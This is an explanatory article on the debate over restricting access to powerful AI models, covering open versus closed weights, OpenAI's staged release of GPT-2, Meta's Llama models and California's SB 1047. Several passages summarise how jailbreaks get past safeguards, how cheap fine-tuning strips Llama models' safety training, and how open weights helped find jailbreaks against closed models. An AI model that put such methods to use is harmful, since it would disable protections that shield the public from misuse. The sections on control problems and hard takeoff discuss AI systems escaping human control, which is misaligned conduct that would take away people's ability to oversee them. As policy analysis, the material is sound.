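# The case for restricting access to powerful AI, and its critics

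## What it means to restrict an AI model, and the argument for doing so

A restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is any deliberate limit on who may use an AI model, its underlying files, the chips needed to train it, or the findings that people make with it. The dispute over these limits concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Many people at the companies that build them think some of these models should not be open to everyone, because the abilities that make a model useful to a biologist or a network engineer would also help someone planning an attack. Other companies, and many researchers outside the industry, think restriction will fail or will do more harm than the misuse it is meant to prevent.

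### Weights, and what a developer can do after release

A model of this kind consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. During training, computers adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well and carries out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has it can run the model without repeating the training.

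A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Users and programs send it requests through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another) and receive only the answers. Every request passes through the developer's service, so the developer can still intervene after release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can update safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can do none of these things to a copy on someone else's machine.

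Some safeguards are part of the downloaded model, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. But a user who has the weights can remove these refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

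A developer who has released a model's weights cannot take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. A developer who finds a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Licence terms give the developer little control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The remaining option is to take precautions before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge.

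Closed models also have weaknesses. Users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past a model's safeguards, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the same access as someone who downloaded an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Unless the weights have been stolen, a developer who learns that a closed model is being misused can still respond.

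### Five places to set a limit

Restrictions can start with chips, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced ones. A government can impose export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He also described how developers can get around the controls through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch, and Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

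A developer can also restrict a model's weights by declining to publish them and guarding them against theft. It must then decide how people will access the model. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access that starts with models nobody outside the company can use, followed by models available only in a particular app, models available through an API, and models that customers can also fine-tune through an API. Next are models with downloadable weights, and last are those whose weights, data and code are all available with no conditions on their use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the earlier work on which this scale draws. Solaiman described release as a gradient, and Shevlane used the name "structured access" for offering a capability through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

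Safeguards on a service like this cost money. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei wrote that the programs Anthropic uses to detect and block output related to biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He worried that competitors would leave such programs out to save money.

A developer can also choose its users. Zhang describes company safety policies under which a model that crosses one danger threshold may go only to verified users, and a model that crosses a higher one may not go to the public at all. Anthropic's Mythos model was kept from the public in this way because of its cyberattack abilities. Under staged release, a milder measure, the developer gradually gives access to more people or releases larger versions of the model, and watches for harm at each step. A government may instead restrict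 access by nationality. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Finally, people can hold back findings, such as a flaw in widely used software or a recipe for a toxin. This doesn't require controlling any model, and governments tried it long before the present debate. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both critics of restriction, give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people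 who knowingly aided a crime.

### Limiting access and halting development

Chip controls aside, none of these measures slows the building of new models. A company that withholds a model still has it, can use it, and can train its successor. Halting development is a separate demand, and its supporters are not always the same people. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) keeps the two apart in its map of the industry's quarrel: Amodei wanted to control access to dangerous capabilities, while more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies petitioned Washington for international tools to slow development deliberately. The blogger danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants frontier development stopped and sees no need to ban open weights, on the ground that the systems closest to improving themselves sit inside the leading companies. (The author works at a company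 that serves open-weight models.)

Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category. Anthropic proposes keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. If a regulator could block models that failed, these tests would still restrict open release, but model by model.

### The argument, premise by premise

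People who favour restriction seldom write their reasoning out as a list, but most versions share these steps:

1. Frontier models give dangerous abilities, or soon will, to people who would otherwise lack them.
2. Some of the people with access will try to misuse those abilities.
3. One successful misuse could be catastrophic.
4. In at least some fields, defence is slower than attack.
5. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
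6. Therefore developers or governments should limit access to such models.

On the first premise, Amodei cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. This estimate is hedged, and the company was assessing its own product. The choice of comparison also matters, because a release decision depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. Moreover, tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks quoted by Zhang.

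The second premise draws on a warning in 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy that new technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. Amodei adds that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but even they did not succeed with a contagious agent. Amodei fears a model that could coach an ordinary person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer with a computer.

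He grants that would-be killers may not take up the offer, because a biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes patience. But he answers that the motive "only has to materialize once". A toy calculation shows how much the risk then depends on each person's chance of carrying out an attack, which nobody knows. If 10 million people have unrestricted access, and each independently has one chance in 100 million per year of carrying out a successful attack, the expected number of attacks over five years is 10⁷ × 10⁻⁸ × 5 = 0.5. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If each person is ten times less likely to succeed, the probability drops to about 5%.

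The third and fourth premises are strongest in biology. A contagious agent spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised across whole populations, and Amodei thinks casualties could run into the millions. He is less worried about cyberattacks, because they are much less likely to kill and he has some hope that defence can keep up. Zhang is more worried about them, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender must cover every opening, and early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. Kapoor and Narayanan counter that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone could use these tools, including attackers, yet they became standard for defenders, who had deeper access to the systems being tested. A reader could therefore accept the argument for biology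 and reject it for software.

Almost nobody disputes the fifth premise. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies in favour of open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control. But the premise doesn't apply to a model that runs on the developer's own service, because the developer can withdraw it. The case for keeping such a model from the public has to rest on the other premises and on doubts about the safeguards.

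Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are factual claims, though several are forecasts. Premise 3 combines a factual question about how many people an attack would kill with a value judgement about how heavily to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that the list omits, that it is right to limit many people who would do no harm in order to stop a few who would. People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about this. Kapoor and Narayanan object most strongly here, because the burden falls on people who are not responsible for the harm. They set a higher bar for limits based on anticipated harm, especially where a milder remedy exists. They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to withstand misuse once a capability has spread, for instance through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Özcan and colleagues instead place the burden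 of proof on those who favour releasing weights, and would allow release only where credible evidence shows that developers can mitigate the risks.

### The replies, and an older norm

Critics answer that the capability spreads anyway. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones. Critics also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, a central claim of the letter Microsoft published. And they warn that control concentrates power. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Reflection, illustrates this danger by noting that three providers handle roughly 88% of US enterprises' AI use through APIs.

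Supporters of restriction concede some of this. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might abuse AI to gain power. Delaying a capability's spread by a few months may still be worthwhile as an adaptation buffer, which is time for defenders to prepare before the capability becomes widely available. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders some time.

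The view that the strongest models need limits is common at the leading closed-model companies, and much of the rest of the industry disputes it. But OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, signed the letter for open weights. Willison (2026) remarked that Anthropic was notably absent from the signatories.

Restriction also departs from a long-standing practice in Silicon Valley. From the 1980s on, open-source programmers published their source code, the human-readable text of a program, so that anyone could study it, change it and pass it on. Much of the internet now runs on such software. The formal definition of open source, whose ten points Mozilla lists, forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. A developer therefore could not reserve an open-source program for vetted security firms or forbid its use in weapons research.

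Open-weight models fit this tradition only in part. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the open-source definition for AI requires. Weights are also harder for an outsider to inspect than source code. A programmer can find and repair a faulty line of source code, but weights are long arrays of numbers, and people learn what they do largely by running the model. The letter's signatories expect openness to make AI more secure, as it did software. Amodei replied for Anthropic that open weights may well make safeguards harder to develop, and that testing should settle the question. Published source code, like published weights, could not be recalled, but for most software nobody minded. Encryption was an exception. The US government put export controls on it for fear of helping criminals, and later dropped most of the controls.

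## OpenAI's turn from openness and the staged release of GPT-2, 2015–2019

OpenAI now sells closed models, but it began as a non-profit laboratory that meant to give its work away. Its founders included the entrepreneurs Sam Altman and Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and its backers committed $1 billion. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

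That is the wording on the company's website today. The press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has "as is possible safely" instead, and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same phrase from OpenAI's site the next day. So the founders had left room for an exception, and in private they had discussed a firmer one. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a plan Altman sent Musk that November, which required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

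### An objection, and a private concession

OpenAI's founders saw openness as a safeguard. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that if many people had AIs, they would stop the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority restrains criminals. He said nothing could counter a single AI far stronger than the rest. Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

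Alexander was less afraid of villains using AI than of careless builders losing control of it. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join him and give him a head start. If he publishes what they discover, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

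The argument assumes that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time, and that the control problem, getting an AI to do what its designers intend, is difficult. Alexander granted that if progress were slow and control easy, OpenAI's plan would make sense, since many people would have roughly equal systems. But he thought a monopoly on AI was a much smaller evil than extinction, and that governments knew how to handle monopolies. If an AI could overpower a government before the government had time to react, that would be a hard takeoff, which is when sharing the research would be most dangerous.

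On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the archive sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour but offered no counter-argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should share less as it neared its goal. He took the company's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term, and Musk answered "Yup".

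The company was partly open about this view. In an answer drafted that March for a fact-checker at *Wired*, its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, said that giving research away was best for now but might not be once a technology was potentially dangerous. The draft did not mention recruitment. A commercial reason for secrecy appeared later, in a January 2018 email that Musk forwarded and sdan (2024) transcribed. Its unnamed writer warned that OpenAI could not match Google's spending, and that by publishing it was helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it realised in early 2017 how much computing advanced AI would take, and that it would need billions of dollars a year. A company raising such sums has reasons unrelated to safety for keeping its results private. These emails do not show how much each motive counted.

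### Bostrom's analysis of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the fullest treatment of the question at the time. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

Bostrom argued that in the short run, openness spreads existing techniques at almost no cost, which is a small but real gain. Over a period long enough for new research, researchers who share their work duplicate less of each other's, but companies may invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves. He was unsure whether requiring every developer to be open would speed progress, but he thought a single laboratory choosing to be open probably would. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the near and medium term.

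For the long run, Bostrom considered both Alexander's control problem and what he called the political problem, which was how to get whoever holds very advanced AI to use it for the common good. Faster progress would leave less time to solve either, though it would also bring the benefits sooner to people now alive. He thought this effect was modest and gave more weight to competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

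A developer with close rivals cannot easily pause. Bostrom supposed that a control method takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A team that does this work may lose its lead to one that skips it. It may also lose its lead if its safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards.

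Openness has a clearer advantage on the political problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolise AI if everyone has the methods. But this depends on what is scarce. Bostrom illustrated the point with a model he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all of them with probability p^k. For a group of n people who share ideas only with each other, these probabilities are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k, so the group's advantage over the lone researcher is (q/p)^k. With ry = 0.1 and ten people in the group, the advantage is about 290-fold if three ideas are missing, but under 7-fold if only one is. Publication reduces the number of missing ideas for everyone, so a small team might supply the last one and win.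 If computing power is the bottleneck instead, rich companies and governments keep their advantage.

Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. Systems built from the same published code might share a flaw, and nothing guarantees that several AIs would stay under human control if one would not.

He then considered Sutskever's private proposal to start open and close later. It could work, because most early findings would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But a laboratory that can reverse its policy of openness has not committed to sharing the eventual benefits, so the policy gives little comfort to people who fear a monopoly. Safety researchers were divided over this. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrated power.

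In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made it official that, although it then published most of its research, it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. The Charter also addressed the race that worried Bostrom. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

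### GPT-2

The company first invoked this clause less than a year later, for GPT-2, a model that wrote text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, but only about half its attempts were reasonable even on subjects well covered in its training data, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

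OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, listed the misuses its researchers feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam or phishing. The researchers, who included Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, released only the smallest version of GPT-2 and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. They knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. They called the decision an experiment and were not sure it was right.

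In May the company settled on staged release, and meanwhile shared the versions it still withheld with selected partners.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | First report on misuse, and a template agreement for sharing models |
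| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI could learn little about most of these efforts, because laboratories keep unfinished work private. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to provide a complete test case of staged release.

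### The search for misuse

Cornell researchers tested whether people believed articles written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* article, had it write the rest, and picked out the most readable results. In one group, 72% of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. A second study used articles that no one had selected and scored their credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers often noticed factual errors but explained them away.

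These scores rose only slightly from the 774-million-parameter version to the full model, and OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the full model. This argument about marginal risk was sound for a single decision, since the smaller version was already public. But if a developer compares each model only with the previous one, small increases in risk could add up to a large one over many releases.

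Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. The models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted such a tool or would gain much from it.

Detection was a weak defence. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company thought a deployed system would need 99.9% or better. For example, if 1% of a million posts are synthetic and a detector errs 5% of the time in both directions, it correctly flags 9,500 posts and wrongly flags 49,500. Middlebury's researchers partly got round this problem with another detector, which missed most text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. Even one or two flagged posts in a hundred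 therefore gave reason to suspect a network of accounts.

OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the talk had faded by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement. They found no one writing code for an attack, but they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. They knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

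### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many academics had objected immediately. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described language researchers' reaction as largely negative. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention. Packt Hub collected some of their posts. Anima Anandkumar called the decision the "opposite of open" and accused the company of spreading fear while thwarting reproducibility. Mark Riedl called it a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the company had done good work, made it look more impressive by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

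The complaint about reproducibility has merit whatever OpenAI's motives were. Outsiders could study the small model and read the paper, but they could not check the claims about the large model. Some researchers also thought wider access would help defenders. GROVER's developers found that their model, which was similar to GPT-2 and wrote fake news, was also good at detecting such text, and they argued for releasing large generators for that reason. Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a model also enables misuse and that no detector is foolproof. Their own detector, built on a different kind of model, outperformed one built on GPT-2.

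OpenAI's defenders were thinking about later models, and wanted laboratories to practise restraint while mistakes would do little harm. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient at the time, argued that considering a model's impact and misuse before releasing it was the only sustainable path for AI research. OpenAI pointed out that biologists and security researchers had long debated what to publish, and thought AI researchers would have to do the same. Its policy director, Jack Clark, expected that the technology could be used for propaganda within a year or two if it matured, and said the company was trying to get ahead of this (quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, 2026).

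Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. GROVER's developers released their model in stages, and the company AI21 published only a version about as large as the models already public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026, no such board decided who could use it. RUSI treats GPT-2 as a precedent for Anthropic's decision.

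The wider trend was towards closing models altogether. Solaiman, lead author of the GPT-2 report, found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that developers had restricted language models more often since GPT-2, especially large companies' powerful models. She thought caution might explain some of this, but also noted that many large companies could now build such models and keep them closed. Staged release could also fail, as it did in 2022 when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

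### What the missing harm can show

GPT-2 is weak evidence that withholding a model prevents harm. OpenAI found no misuse, but the model may have been too poor to be worth misusing, since it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably. The delay may also have deterred some unskilled users, the people OpenAI thought it would mainly affect, while skilled users may have misused the model undetected. Nobody can separate these explanations, because no identical model was released in full in February for comparison. The best evidence that the fear was exaggerated is that the 774-million-parameter version, which was almost as persuasive as the full model, was public for more than two months before the full release in November without any misuse coming to light.

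The critics were therefore right that the danger was smaller than the announcement had led people to expect. Whether the precaution was foolish depends on how likely the harm looked in February and how much the nine-month delay hindered other researchers. OpenAI didn't quantify either. A false alarm may also make people take the next warning less seriously.

The case is more useful as evidence about the limits of staged release. OpenAI could learn about the larger versions from the smaller ones because the larger ones were better at much the same things. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly at the next size, releasing smaller versions first would not reveal it. OpenAI also could not undo any stage, because it was publishing the model's weights. And it could delay access only as long as other groups capable of building a similar model chose not to release one.

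### Second thoughts

In March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model, Sutskever told *The Verge* that the company had been wrong to share its work openly. He had written the same to Musk in 2016, privately and less bluntly. Yet in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, and in July 2026 it signed the letter in favour of open weights. It still did not release the weights of its strongest models.

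Alexander has partly changed his mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August 2026, he said that in 2015 he had not known how much would depend on computing power and training. He had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained it to become a frontier developer. People who download a model today can use it, but he thinks they cannot improve on it as a frontier company could. He is now neutral on open weights and would wait for a first serious incident before pressing for limits.

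Hibbard (2016) had already answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to how much computing the first human-level AI would need, and Bostrom had left open whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, Dr. Amoral needs a data centre as well as the plans, and publishing a model's weights does much less to tighten the race. That weakens Alexander's original case for secrecy, but not the worry OpenAI raised over GPT-2, because someone can misuse a finished model without building a better one.

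## Meta's Llama models, marginal risk and California's SB 1047, 2023–2024

OpenAI ended its staged release by publishing all of GPT-2. Meta tried a different limit in early 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights it offered only to researchers. They had to apply, Meta approved applications case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, in March, the weights leaked and anyone could download them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected such leaks to be frequent, because a model's weights usually fit in a file of under 256 gigabytes that people can share without a trace. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about the release (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*,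 2024).

Meta responded by making its next models more open, publishing the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023 and those of Llama 3 by mid-2024. Llama 2's licence still barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and nobody could use the model's output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the formal definition of open source, called Meta's use of the term misleading. Seger and colleagues saw commercial reasons for releasing a model this way, since a company can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and openness is good for its reputation.

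### The case for keeping some weights closed

Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. They argued that this would stop being true for some highly capable models, perhaps soon, and that developers should not publish those models' weights, "at least initially".

Seger and colleagues argued that AI differs from ordinary software, where publishing a flaw tends to help defenders. Attackers could often have found the flaw anyway, programmers can usually repair it completely, and automatic updates protect most users by installing the repair. With an AI model, faults are harder to locate, repairs are often partial, and some users of downloaded weights have a reason not to install a safety patch, since it often removes something the model could do. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance between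 attack and defence varies from model to model.

They also thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as letting independently chosen auditors download the weights, paying bounties to people who report dangerous behaviour, or releasing a model in stages. They thought governments should use liability law or licensing to make developers assess the risks if they would not do so voluntarily.

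They did not think the models of 2023 posed the most extreme risks, but they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might. They cited Anthropic, which had said that year that its models' effect on biological misuse was probably small but could become serious in two to three years.

### What it cost to remove the safeguards

Meta had invested heavily in training Llama 2's chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid this training for less than $200. Afterwards the largest model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests and did about as well as before on tests of general ability. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train that model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, more than 8,000 times the cost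 of removing its safeguards.

The price had fallen further by July 2024, when *Badllama 3* reported doing the same to the largest Llama 3 model it tested for under $2.50, and to a smaller one for under 50 cents. Most people would not need to do this themselves, because one person can do it and share the result.

These experiments measured whether a model would answer, not whether its answer would help an attacker. A model with little information about pathogens would still give poor advice about them after it stopped refusing. Seger and colleagues noted that giving a model new dangerous abilities is harder than removing its filters, because it takes suitable data and more expertise. Closed models had a similar weakness when developers let customers fine-tune them, though the developers could inspect the customers' data. Researchers also used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to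 find prompts that got past the safeguards of the closed models GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, critics of restriction quoted earlier, were among the 25 authors who replied in February 2024. Some of their co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The group argued that studies of misuse often showed only that a model could do something harmful. To justify restricting open weights, they said, a study would have to show marginal risk, the harm that the release itself adds.

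They proposed six steps for finding out, adapted from how computer-security specialists analyse threats, and applied the steps to seven published studies. One of these, by Julian Hazell, concerned spear phishing, in which a scammer writes to a particular person while posing as someone they trust.

| Step | What an analyst asks about phishing | Kapoor and colleagues on Hazell's study |
|---|---|---|
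| Threat | Who would send the emails, and how? | Clear: low-skilled scammers who leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm does phishing do already? | Partial: examples, but no estimate of the total |
| Existing defences | How many such emails do mail services and operating systems stop? | Missing |
| Evidence of added risk | Does an open model help scammers get past those defences? | Missing |
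| Ease of defence | Could defenders adapt, perhaps with AI of their own? | Partial: some ideas, but no test of whether they are needed |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the conclusion to hold? | Missing: for instance, that writing was the expensive part |

Some invented figures show why the baseline matters. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 tailored emails a month, filters stop 95% of them, and one in 1,000 of the rest succeeds. The gang has five victims a month. If it could trick a closed model into helping, it might send 200,000 emails and have ten victims. With an open model, it might send 220,000 and have eleven. AI adds six victims, only one of them because the weights were published. If the filters improve to stop 97.5% of emails, the gang with the open model has between five and six victims, hardly more than it had without AI.

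Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies. They concluded that those six did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, but added that the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

Their own two analyses reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because defenders benefit from such tools too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not give attackers the advantage. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, easily remove the filters, and run the result on a phone. It was too late to stop those models from spreading, but platforms could still act against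 versions made for this purpose and against the images.

The method therefore doesn't always favour openness. But it can't settle cases where nobody has collected the evidence, because an unmeasured risk can look the same as a small one. In such cases, someone who thinks developers must first show that a release is safe, as Özcan and colleagues do, would withhold the weights, while someone who wants proof of harm before any restriction would publish them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework could not decide such questions alone, since it neither weighs risks against benefits nor covers dangers that no one has thought of.

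### The US government decides to wait

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for an official report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

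The officials adopted the idea of marginal risk and made it stricter. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed models, other technology, and the open models already available, and few risks met that test. On biological and chemical weapons, they wrote that no current model gave people more help than the internet did, a question that researchers later tested in trials with volunteers. They pointed out that someone with a design for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In cybersecurity, attackers already had free tools and might not switch. The officials thought help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant risk in the near term, although Hazell's study had not shown how much open models added.

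Restricting the release of weights would also make AI less transparent and hinder safety research, and it might drive investment to more permissive countries. If other countries went on publishing weights, the risk would remain. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had found for open-source software.

The officials saw a weakness in waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already available, so they might find proof of a serious danger only after a developer had released the weights. The officials therefore advised the government to watch the leading closed models for early warnings and to measure how long open models took to catch up. If the danger grew, the government could still restrict the release of later models. The officials' mandate excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although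 people were already using such models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

### SB 1047

Some Californian legislators wanted binding rules sooner. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. In a June analysis for legislators, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Kapoor and colleagues had estimated that training the whole Llama 2 series cost around $6 million.

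A later text of the bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), sets out developers' duties. Before training a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan, with a redacted version for the public. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 would also need a yearly independent audit.

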